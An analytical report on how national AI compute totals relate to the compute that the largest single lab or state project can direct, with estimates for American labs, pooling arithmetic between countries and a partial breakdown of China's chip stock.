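# National AI compute totals and the compute of the largest single project

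## What a national compute total counts, and what one project can use

A national AI compute total is an estimate of the processing power of all the AI chips in a country, or of all those its companies own. Governments and analysts use such totals to judge which countries are best placed to build advanced AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, put the United States' share at almost three-quarters of the world total in May 2025.

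No single American organization has close to that much compute to work with. OpenAI probably used more than any other AI developer at the end of 2025. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI's share was 10 to 15 percent of the AI compute then running worldwide. OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

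The difference between a country's total compute and what one project can use matters because a model or research program runs on the chips that one organization can direct. A country whose chips are split among a dozen competing firms cannot use them all for one goal without first bringing them together, which is called "pooling". The largest project in a country is the single laboratory or state program that directs the most compute, and its project share is the fraction of the country's compute stock that it can use. A country with a small stock and a large project share might have a project as big as that of a rival with more compute.

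### Chips, operations and the H100-equivalent

An AI chip is a processor built to do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind, but Google (TPU), Amazon (Trainium) and Huawei (Ascend) design their own. Companies install these chips by the tens or hundreds of thousands in data centers, which supply electricity, cooling and fast connections between them.

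Most of the calculations are additions and multiplications of numbers with fractional parts, and each counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP. The size of a computing job is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100 has a rated peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a compact format that is less precise but faster to process. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses the H100 as its unit. The number of H100-equivalents, or H100e, in a set of identical chips is the number of chips multiplied by the ratio of each chip's peak 8-bit speed to the H100's. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each with a rated peak about 2.3 times the H100's, come to about 2.3 million H100e.

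The unit is convenient but somewhat crude, because it uses rated peak speed, which no chip sustains in practice, and ignores memory and the links between chips. Leaving out memory and links can make a large difference. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity for running AI agents, measured by an index that accounts for memory and communication, had grown 4.6-fold.

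AI developers use their chips for training, inference and experiments. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data, and a big training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Inference means running a finished model, usually to answer customers. Experiments are trial runs, mostly small, that researchers use to find out what is worth doing at full scale. "Research compute" covers training, experiments and any AI systems that do research work themselves, but not the chips that serve customers.

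### From chips sold to chips running

Estimates of the world's compute start from sales. Epoch AI builds its ownership figures mainly on the revenue that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom (which supplies Google's TPUs) recognize when they deliver hardware. The recipient is often a company that assembles servers, so a chip may count as sold while it is still in a warehouse or not yet installed in a rack.

Vendors had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running by then if chips take three months to go from delivery to operation, and about 12 million if they take six. The delay has such a large effect because the stock roughly tripled during 2025, so a large part of all the AI chips ever sold had left the vendors only recently. Direct evidence on the length of the delay is limited. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed an installation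 time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by the end of the year. But overheating racks reportedly delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 chips by months in early 2025.

The delay between buying chips and running them distorts shares as well as totals, because dividing a laboratory's running chips by a country's purchased chips understates the laboratory's share. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e running at the end of 2025. That is 9 percent of all chips sold, but 11 percent of the chips running if installation takes three months, and 15 percent if it takes six.

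Totals also go out of date fast. By Epoch AI's count, the capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a figure for December 2025 is a poor guide to absolute quantities a year later. Shares should stay accurate for longer, though OpenAI and Anthropic have lately grown faster than the rest of the industry.

### Owners and users

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle owned over 70 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). These five American companies are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies that own data centers. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rent abroad.

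OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic (in 2025) from Amazon and Google. A count by owner attributes those chips to the cloud providers, so it shows very little compute for either company.

At Google and Meta the mismatch runs the other way, since the parent company owns far more than its AI laboratory gets. Google is the clearest case, because Epoch AI has published each step of its estimate for Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Google owned about 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 3.42 million were running. Its chief financial officer has said that around half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, the division that sells computing to other firms. Some of that half still serves DeepMind's work, because business customers reach its Gemini models through the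 cloud division. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's part of the cloud half at 35 percent and its part of the internal half at 57 percent, which gives

0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.46

of the running chips, or about 1.58 million H100e. The remainder goes to outside customers (Anthropic among them) and to Google's other products, such as advertising and search. At Meta the main competing use is the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements.

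Google owned more AI chips than any other company, but its laboratory, DeepMind, used only about a third as many as Google owned, and perhaps fewer than OpenAI, which owned almost none. The comparison with OpenAI is uncertain because the 35 and 57 percent figures are informed guesses, and Epoch AI's 90 percent range for DeepMind, 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e, is wide enough that either laboratory could have used more.

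A developer's models may also run on chips it does not control. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that may be equivalent to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. OpenAI may have no power to move those chips to research, and Epoch AI leaves them out of OpenAI's total. Google's management, by contrast, could in principle move chips from advertising to DeepMind next week, though it would lose revenue. Figures for use show the current project share, while figures for ownership better indicate who would have to agree to increase it.

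A country's compute stock can mean the chips on its soil or the chips its firms own. Epoch AI's list of large data centers includes a campus in the United Arab Emirates that the Emirati firm G42 owns and OpenAI is to use. Its chips count as Emirati under either definition, even though the user is an American lab. Data centers that American hyperscalers build abroad count as American only if the total goes by ownership.

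### The part for research, and the part for one run

A laboratory that sells its models has to use many of its chips to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. That leaves about 0.9 million H100e for research, or between 5 and 8 percent of the AI compute running in the world at the time. The split is a business decision and changes over time. The research share was higher in 2024, when OpenAI had fewer customers to serve.

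Only a small part of research and development (R&D) compute goes into the training runs that produce released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies for which spending figures exist. Final runs took 9.6 percent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3 percent and 22.6 percent at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference compute in 2024, so the final runs of all the models it released took about 7 percent of its compute spending that year.

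These are shares of spending. The final runs' share of the operations performed was probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a well-prepared final run does. Denain and Wu also consider whether companies behind the frontier can skip some experiments by learning from the leaders what works. MiniMax's high figure fits that idea and Z.ai's does not, but three companies are too few to settle it. If the idea is right, a trailing project needs less research compute than the leader did to reach the same model.

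A yearly share also does not show how much of a laboratory's compute one run can use while it lasts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in 2024 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Over that year, OpenAI's fleet grew from the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s to 386,000. The midpoints of these ranges suggest that the run used around a third of the company's chips for several months.

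The size of such a run in FLOP follows from a short multiplication:

FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve on useful work. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for the main phase of training on the Nvidia H800, a version of the H100 made for China. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, so 100,000 of them running for 100 days at 25 percent utilization would perform about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A frontier run is one that uses about as much compute as the largest run of its time, so the threshold rises every year.

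### Why shares in gigawatts and in H100e disagree

Companies often disclose the electrical power of their data centers but not their chip counts, so many national comparisons are in gigawatts. A power figure may cover the chips alone, all the computing equipment, or the whole site with its cooling. A whole site draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. More important for comparing countries, the amount of computing per gigawatt varies greatly with the hardware. The figures below are derived from Epoch AI's specifications and, for Huawei, from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which describes a data center in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100e on 170 megawatts. They all count the power of all the computing equipment.

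| Hardware | Watts per H100e | H100e per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 | 830 | 1.21 million |
| Google TPUs (fleet average) | 990 | 1.01 million |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1,330 | 0.75 million |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1,450 | 0.69 million |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C (Horinger) | 2,100 | 0.48 million |

Huawei's chips need about two and a half times as much electricity as Nvidia's GB200 for the same rated speed, so China's share of world compute depends heavily on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, gives China 11.5 percent of the total in gigawatts but only about 5 percent in H100e. Gigawatts are the right measure for planning a power grid, but H100e is a better guide to how much computing a project can do. The H100e figure may still overstate the computing power of Huawei's chips if they fall further below their rated speed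 in practice than Nvidia's do.

### Takeoff, and why a modest lead might count

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers: proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. Takeoff is the period in which such systems drive AI capabilities from about human level to far beyond it. Guesses about how long it would last range from months to many years.

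When people do the research, a laboratory's compute limits how many experiments it can run, and its payroll limits how many researchers it can employ. Once AI does the research, research compute determines both how many researchers a project has and how many experiments they can do, because the AI researchers also need chips. Any discovery that makes AI more efficient then lets the project run more or better researchers on the same chips. A project that starts slightly ahead makes such discoveries slightly sooner and can use them to find the next ones.

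OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that pace, a project with 25 percent more compute than its rival is roughly two months ahead (log 1.25 ÷ log 4 is 0.16 of a year), and one with twice as much is roughly six months ahead. In ordinary competition, the follower closes a two-month gap with its next delivery of chips. If a takeoff packed years of progress into those two months, the follower could not build a data center in time to catch up. Epoch AI found that buildings at Horinger took about two years on average from the start of the shell to full operation. The only chips that could reach the follower in time would be ones somebody else was already using.

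The lead might also not compound. Each discovery may be harder to make than the last, which would slow the leader first. A follower that copies or steals the leader's methods also benefits from them without doing the research.

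## Turning a ratio between countries into a ratio between projects

Suppose country A has a compute stock N_A, of which its largest project can use a fraction a. Country B has a stock N_B and a project share b. Each project's compute is the stock multiplied by the share, so

project ratio = (N_A × a) / (N_B × b)

The ratio between the projects equals the national ratio, N_A / N_B, multiplied by a / b. If both countries concentrate their chips to the same degree, the projects differ by as much as the countries do. If B concentrates more, the gap between the projects is smaller than the gap between the countries, and can close or reverse. *Why America Wins*, from the AI Futures Project (the group behind the AI 2027 scenario), applies this argument to China. It assumes that America has five times China's compute and argues that China could still catch up or even lead by concentrating its chips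 better.

B's largest project matches A's when the project ratio is 1, which gives the matching threshold:

b = a × N_A / N_B

If the right-hand side is more than 1, A's largest project has more compute than all of country B, so B could not match it even by pooling everything it has.

### An example with round numbers

Suppose country A has 60 units of compute and country B has 12, a national ratio of 5. If A's largest project has 15 percent of A's compute, or 9 units, B can match it by pooling 75 percent of its own compute. If A's largest project has 30 percent, or 18 units, B would need 150 percent of its compute, so it can't match the project even by pooling everything.

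Pooling still helps B a great deal in the second case. If B's largest project had also started with 30 percent of its country's stock, it would have been behind by a factor of 5, and pooling everything would cut the gap to a factor of 1.5. For projects that quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, those gaps equal about 14 months and about three and a half months of growth, respectively.

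The share that B has to pool depends on both numbers:

| A's project share | National ratio 3 | National ratio 5 | National ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
| 15% | 45% | 75% | out of reach |
| 20% | 60% | 100% | out of reach |
| 30% | 90% | out of reach | out of reach |

A's national total is useful here only for estimating the size of A's largest project. If that project is known to have 9 units, B needs 9 of its 12 units to match it, whether A has 60 units in total or 600. A good estimate of the leading laboratory's compute is therefore more useful for this purpose than a good estimate of the country's.

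When the share and the total come from separate estimates, they have to count the same chips. Mixing chips sold with chips running can make a true share of 15 percent look like 9 percent, as it could for OpenAI. At a national ratio of 5, that error would lower B's threshold from 75 percent to 45 percent. Rented chips can cause a similar error. If N_B counts only chips on B's soil and B's project also rents some abroad, the project could in principle have more compute than N_B.

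### Matching a run and matching a research program

A project puts only part of its compute into any one training run, so comparing runs also requires knowing what share of each project's compute goes to the run. If A's 18-unit project devotes 20 percent to its main run, the run gets 3.6 units. B's project, which has all 12 of B's units, can match that by devoting 30 percent to a run. B's project then has 8.4 units left for everything else, while A's has 14.4.

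B could even match the run without pooling all its compute. If it pooled 60 percent of its stock, or 7.2 units, and put half into the run, the run would again get 3.6 units. That would leave only 3.6 units for other work, a quarter of what A has. A run is easier to match than a research program because B can put a larger share of its smaller project into the run, leaving less for experiments.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) uses this reasoning to explain why American export controls on advanced chips did not stop Chinese companies from training competitive models. It compares compute to factory equipment. A company with fewer production lines can still make one flagship product, but cannot make as many products or serve as large a market.

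How much B loses by cutting experiments depends on whether it can learn from A what works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute could compensate by using it more efficiently. A method that both sides adopt doesn't change the ratio between them, so the smaller laboratory catches up only through gains that favor it. Epoch AI doubts that it will discover methods faster than the leaders, since testing whether an idea works at large scale takes a lot of compute. Copying is slow, because a laboratory that knew exactly how to reproduce a new model on its release day might still need three months to train its own, and the leaders can copy too.

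The most promising shortcut in Epoch AI's analysis is distillation, which loosely means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The evidence on how much it helps is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training data, but other techniques also contributed to that result. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

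Even a twofold gain for B alone would matter in the example, because B's 12 units would then be equivalent to 24. But the gain would help B reproduce what A's models can already do, not find methods that A lacks, and A could end the gain by keeping its best models in-house.

"Everything else" also includes serving customers, which can shift the comparison in B's favor. If A's project spent half its compute on customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, it would have 9 units for research, including the run, while a state project in B that served nobody could use all 12. B's project would then have more research compute despite having less compute in total. It could easily lose that lead, though, because A's project already controls the other 9 units and could move many of them to research by turning customers away and giving up the revenue.

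### Chip quality and utilization

The formula assumes that a unit of compute does the same work in both countries. To compare actual runs, each side needs the whole chain:

compute of a run = chips × peak speed per chip × project share × share in the run × utilization × time

Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), written for AI 2027, sizes that scenario's training runs in much the same way, starting from the world's compute.

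Chip quality can change a national ratio several-fold. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, about four times as many. In H100e, the estimates are 0.88 million and 23 million, a ratio of about 26. H100e totals already include this difference in rated speed, so multiplying them by chip quality would count it twice.

The conversion still needs a separate term for utilization, which depends heavily on software. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how Huawei's Pangu team trained a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 of the company's Ascend chips. The team raised utilization from 18.9 percent, in an earlier setup with about 4,000 chips, to 30.0 percent, mainly by reducing the time chips spent waiting for data from one another and by balancing the work among them. Throughput rose 2.4-fold, with a factor of 1.5 from the extra chips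 and 1.6 from better utilization.

The best hardware does not guarantee high utilization either. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21 percent for steady training on Nvidia's B300, or 18 percent including the slow periods after restarts. The models and software differed from Huawei's, and Huawei's run was small by frontier standards, so the comparison does not show that Huawei's chips are easier to use well. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to fall further below their rated speed than Nvidia's, because Huawei's software is much less mature.

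If B's chips run at lower utilization than A's, the share of its stock that B must pool to match A's project rises in proportion. At equal utilization, B would need to pool 75 percent of its 12 units to match a project of 9 units. If A's chips run at 30 percent of peak and B's at 20, B needs one and a half times as many units for the same work. That is 13.5 units, or 112.5 percent of its stock, so B could not match A's project even by pooling all its chips.

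Together, the multipliers explain how a large national total can produce only modest models. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) noted that Huawei's chips could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations a year, but judged them insufficient for leading models because dozens of developers shared them, much of the capacity went to inference, and large Huawei clusters had poor utilization.

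They do not put numbers on these losses, but illustrative ones show the scale. If one project had 10 percent of the chips, put 30 percent of those into a run of 100 days and achieved 25 percent utilization, the run would come to

10²⁸ × 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.25 × (100 / 365) ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Pooling all the chips would raise that to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, put GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Grok 3's at about 4 × 10²⁶. Grok 3 was the most compute-intensive model they knew of in July 2025. On these assumptions, pooling would take the project from the scale of GPT-4 to about half that of Grok 3.

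### If A pools too

B's gain from pooling lasts only while A's chips stay divided. If both countries pool everything, the projects have 60 units and 12, and the ratio returns to 5. The ratio is also 5 whenever the two shares are equal.

A can also respond with much less effort than B. At a national ratio of 5, one percent of A's stock equals five percent of B's. Suppose B has pooled 75 percent of its stock to match A's 9-unit project. A can surpass B's entire stock by raising its project's share of A's stock from 15 percent to just over 20 percent. That takes a little over 3 of the 51 units that A's largest project does not yet use, which A might get through one merger or one large rental contract.

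Berg and Ho estimate that consolidating American compute under one organization would multiply the largest project's compute by four to five. If A fully pooled its compute, the same multiplier would raise its 9 units to between 36 and 45, at least three times B's total.

More compute in one project does not guarantee proportionally faster progress. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a centralized Western project would probably be more bureaucratic and might innovate less than several competing ones. It adds that centralizing might prompt China to do the same, perhaps more efficiently. A has the advantage if both sides pool compute equally well, but B could stay level for a while if it pools faster or loses less to bureaucracy.

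### What the national total still measures

The compute outside a country's largest project is a reserve that the project might later be able to use. In the example, after B pools 75 percent of its compute, it has 3 units in reserve and A has 51. Two projects of the same size can therefore have very different prospects. How useful the reserve is depends on how quickly, and on what terms, its owners or users would give it up.

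A larger total also allows more independent attempts. With 60 units, A could support six projects of 9 units each, while B could support one. If each project had an independent 20 percent chance of finding an important new method, B's chance would be 20 percent and the chance that at least one of A's projects found it would be 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74 percent. Real laboratories hire from the same pool of researchers and often pursue the same ideas, so the true advantage is smaller. A single big project can also try many things at once. Epoch AI calculates that a laboratory with a million H100e could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs simultaneously. Separate companies add differences in judgment, since one manager's mistaken bet does not commit the other companies to it.

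A country's total compute also limits how widely it can use AI. RAND treats AI systems as virtual employees, whose number depends on the compute available to run them. It estimated in 2025 that America had roughly ten times China's compute, which would let America employ about ten times as many, in drug discovery and logistics as well as in AI research. B's pooled project could use its chips to serve the economy only by taking them away from research. If it kept them for research, the rest of B's economy would have 3 units to share, and AI companies there would earn less from customers and so have less to spend on the next generation of chips.

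## How American AI compute is divided among owners and laboratories

### The owners

Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google owned the most, and about three-quarters of its compute consisted of its own TPUs.

An Epoch AI newsletter item gives the same five hyperscalers a lower share, about two-thirds of the total, up from about 60 percent at the start of 2024. The figures for early 2024 also differ, so different end dates can't fully explain the gap, and Epoch AI probably revised its data. Other counts are lower because they leave out Oracle or cover only Nvidia's chips, of which the five own around 60 percent. Their share of all chips is higher because Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips count entirely as theirs.

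The hyperscalers rarely disclose how many chips they buy, but Nvidia says its largest cloud customers account for around half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates and each company's capital spending. For most of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounted for 21 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue, Meta about 13, Google and Amazon about 9 each, and Oracle 7 or 8. The split is less certain than the group's total because Nvidia's statements cover only the total.

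Among the smaller American owners, CoreWeave had about 0.85 million H100e at the end of 2025, including chips it had not yet installed. SpaceX's AI subsidiary had about 0.55 million, and Tesla reported 0.12 million in September 2025. Including these three, American companies owned at least 78 percent of the AI compute sold by then. Smaller American cloud firms would raise that share slightly.

### What the five largest laboratories use

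Epoch AI published estimates in September 2026 of the compute that five American laboratories were using in December 2025, whoever owned the chips.

| Laboratory | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power disclosure |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guessed share |
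| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Chip counts at two sites |

OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. To convert this into a number of chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's fleet grew in the same mix of chip models that Nvidia was selling, and divides the capacity by the power each model draws once installed. The main uncertainty is whether the 1.9 gigawatts covers only computing equipment or the whole site, including cooling. Epoch AI gives the whole-site reading a 10 percent chance, and under it OpenAI had just over 1 million H100e. A separate calculation supports the higher estimate, which assumes the 1.9 gigawatts covers only computing equipment. OpenAI reportedly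 spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, enough to rent about 1.64 million H100e at the prices of the time.

The Anthropic estimate rests on a weaker source, a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an interest in how that comparison looked. The figure is about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025, $6.8 billion, was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips could explain part of the mismatch. Growth late in the year could too, because it would show up fully in December's capacity but only partly in the annual bill. Data from individual sites rule out a very low figure. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e at the end of the year. Anthropic probably also used most or all of a 200,000 H100e site in Mississippi, and it rented Nvidia chips and TPUs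 elsewhere.

The main uncertainty about the compute of DeepMind and Meta's laboratory is the share of the parent company's chips that each one gets. The evidence on DeepMind is indirect. Its parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 in a category it describes as mainly shared AI research and development, not far below OpenAI's R&D spending of about $19 billion. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training takes around 40 percent of all Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that half goes to its cloud division, because only about 10 percent would be left for DeepMind's consumer products, advertising, search and everything else.

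Meta had about 1.72 million H100 equivalents running, and Epoch AI assigns 52 percent of them to Meta's AI laboratory, with a range of 33 to 81 percent. Epoch AI calls this share "pretty rough". It is based partly on offhand podcast remarks that recommender systems used 50 to 60 percent of Meta's GPUs in mid-2025.

SpaceXAI's figure is the most certain, because nearly all its chips were at two sites near Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2, and SpaceX has disclosed much of what they contain. It is unclear how much of a second cluster at Colossus 2 was running by the end of December. Epoch AI's documentation gives a median of 0.64 million H100e instead of 0.62 million, a negligible difference.

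If chips take three months to install, these estimates imply that American companies had about 12.6 million H100e running at the end of 2025 and that OpenAI used about 14 percent of that compute, which is the American project share. If installation takes six months, the share is about 18 percent. At a national ratio of 5, a rival country would have to pool 70 to 90 percent of its own compute to match OpenAI.

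### Growth in 2026

Most of the evidence for 2026 is about spending. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, roughly triple the 2025 figure. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is about four-fifths of OpenAI's planned quarterly average, so Anthropic has probably closed much of the gap, though it may be paying more per chip.

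SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at Colossus by mid-2026. It rented part of that to Anthropic and kept around 1.1 million for its own laboratory.

The world's total AI compute is growing almost as fast as the leaders' compute. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total grows about 3.3-fold a year. If OpenAI's compute quadrupled again in 2026, its share of the world total would rise by only about a fifth, for example from 11 to 13 percent.

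### The compute outside the five laboratories

The medians for the five laboratories add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38 percent of the world's running compute if installation takes three months, and about 47 percent if it takes six. The six-month figure allows for Google and Meta having fewer chips running for their laboratories to use. Without that adjustment, it would be 51 percent. The five laboratories probably used less than half in either case, though their individual ranges are wide enough that a small majority is possible.

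Nobody has a full account of how the rest is used. Google's and Meta's other activities accounted for as much as 2.7 million H100e, some of which Google rented to Anthropic. Epoch AI says much of the remainder probably goes to smaller language-model developers, companies running freely downloadable models, and AI for images, audio, biology and robotics. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which may use as much as 5 percent of the world total in addition to the compute in the laboratories' own figures. About 15 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025 came from what it calls "sovereign AI", meaning national projects outside the United States that governments promote and companies usually own.

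Much of this compute would be of little immediate use to a national project. Chips in France or Singapore are abroad and often foreign-owned, and customers already rely on the chips that serve OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. A national project could more easily draw on the companies that have both a leading laboratory and a large fleet of their own chips.

### What Google and Meta could move to their own laboratories

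Google had about twice as much compute running as DeepMind used, and it could give DeepMind more without a merger or a government order. Epoch AI's median shares imply roughly this division of Google's running chips at the end of 2025:

| Use | H100e |
|---|---|
| DeepMind's research and consumer products | 0.97 million |
| DeepMind's models for business customers, through Google Cloud | 0.60 million |
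| Other Google Cloud customers | 1.11 million |
| Advertising, search and other internal uses | 0.74 million |

If Google gave DeepMind all the chips it uses for other internal work, DeepMind would have about 2.3 million H100e, a third more than OpenAI. If Google also took back the chips it rents to outside customers, DeepMind would have 3.4 million, or about 27 percent of running American compute. Google could therefore decide on its own to create a project that a country with a fifth of America's compute could not match, even by pooling all its chips.

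Google would find it harder to give DeepMind the chips that outside customers use, because large cloud contracts often run for years. Meta, for example, agreed in 2025 to buy $10 billion of computing from Google over six years. Anthropic is also a customer, so some of the chips DeepMind gained would come from a competing American laboratory.

No outside contract prevents Google from reassigning its internal chips, but they bring in a lot of money. Epoch AI says Google's advertising revenue is similar to Meta's, which is over $200 billion a year. It also estimates that Google's own chips cost the company less than $1 per H100e per hour. At that price, the 0.74 million H100e in other internal uses cost at most $6.5 billion a year, so Google would lose more than that if its advertising revenue fell by little more than 3 percent. Meta attributes much of a recent 30 percent rise in time spent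 on Instagram videos to AI recommendations, which suggests that switching such systems off could reduce advertising revenue by far more than 3 percent. However, moving a tenth of the chips to other work might reduce revenue very little if the recommendations would be nearly as good without them.

While chips are for sale, getting more of them costs Google less than taking compute from its main business. It agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 GPUs, or about 280,000 H100e. That is about $4.50 per H100e per hour, several times the estimated cost of Google's own chips. Google may want these GPUs for cloud customers who insist on Nvidia hardware, but the price suggests that it was reluctant to free the same amount of compute internally. It might divert compute from its main business if no more chips were available at any price, or if management thought that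 Google would lose the search business anyway by falling behind in AI. Google's leaders already saw ChatGPT as an existential threat to search in 2023.

Meta has fewer chips to reassign but also fewer commitments, since it had no cloud business in 2025 and owed no compute to outside customers. If Meta had given its laboratory every running chip, the laboratory would have had about 1.8 million H100e, the same level as OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised the laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute" that year, but Epoch AI's median estimate of the laboratory's share of Meta's chips rises only from 45 percent in 2024 to 52 percent in 2025. Both estimates are too uncertain to show how far Meta kept the promise.

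Microsoft and Amazon also own very large fleets of AI chips, but their own laboratories are less advanced, and they rent much of their compute to OpenAI and Anthropic. Moving chips to their own laboratories could therefore make the largest American project smaller.

### Research and customers inside OpenAI

The even split of OpenAI's 2025 compute between research and serving users is an estimate based on reported spending, and other reports conflict on it. Epoch AI estimates that about $8 billion of the $16.3 billion cloud bill went to R&D compute. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts 2025 inference spending at $8.4 billion, which is consistent with that estimate.

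OpenAI's 2025 accounts, as TechSpot reported them, suggest a larger share for research. They show $10.59 billion of R&D spending going to Microsoft alone. If all of that paid for computing, research took about 65 percent of the cloud bill. Epoch AI itself assumed, in an analysis of how profitable OpenAI's models are, that 40 percent of the company's compute went to inference while GPT-5 was its main model, leaving 60 percent for research.

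According to leaked documents described in Where's Your Ed At's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share*, however, OpenAI spent $8.67 billion on inference in the first nine months of 2025. A full year at that rate would cost $11.6 billion, or about 70 percent of the cloud bill, if the two sums cover the same kind of spending. Based on all these sources, OpenAI's research compute at the end of 2025 could have been from 0.5 to 1.1 million H100e.

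That uncertainty makes it hard to say which laboratory had the largest research program. Alphabet's spending suggests that DeepMind used about 1 million H100e for research and development, possibly more than OpenAI. Anthropic put most of its 2025 compute spending into research and training. If its chips were divided the same way, it had at least 0.6 million H100e for research and was closer to OpenAI in research compute than in total compute.

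OpenAI's compute spending may have shifted back toward research in 2026. Sacra reports a projection of $14.1 billion for inference that year, 28 percent of the $50 billion that Brockman expected OpenAI to spend on compute. But the two figures come from different sources, and inference spending may have exceeded the projection, since Sacra puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $40 billion by July.

OpenAI could use a larger share of its compute for research by serving fewer customers, but it rents nearly all its chips. If it gave up much of its revenue, it would need investors to cover the rent, or it would lose the compute it had just moved to research. Google owns its chips and would still have them after a bad year for advertising.

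## How Chinese AI compute is divided, and what its full total would match

A Chinese project would have needed about 1.74 million H100e to match OpenAI at the end of 2025, and it is unclear whether all of China had that many. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies owned about 1.1 million, a little over 5 percent of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by then. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, gives a total of 2.8 million, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. ChinaTalk's total is higher mainly because it includes more kinds of chips, and the two estimates are nearly the same for the chips that both count.

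### What the estimates include

Epoch AI's *Methodology* assigns to China all of Huawei's Ascend chips and the chips that Nvidia and AMD sold there legally. ChinaTalk adds the chips of smaller Chinese makers, smuggled chips, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The table below shows ChinaTalk's estimates and a higher estimate of smuggled chips from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

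| Part of the stock, around the end of 2025 | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 million | 0.40–0.57 million |
| Chips from Chinese makers | 0.90 million | 0.56–1.10 million |
| Smuggled chips, lower estimate | 0.45 million | 0.19–1.35 million |
| Smuggled chips, higher estimate | 0.66 million | 0.29–1.59 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 0.60–1.80 million |

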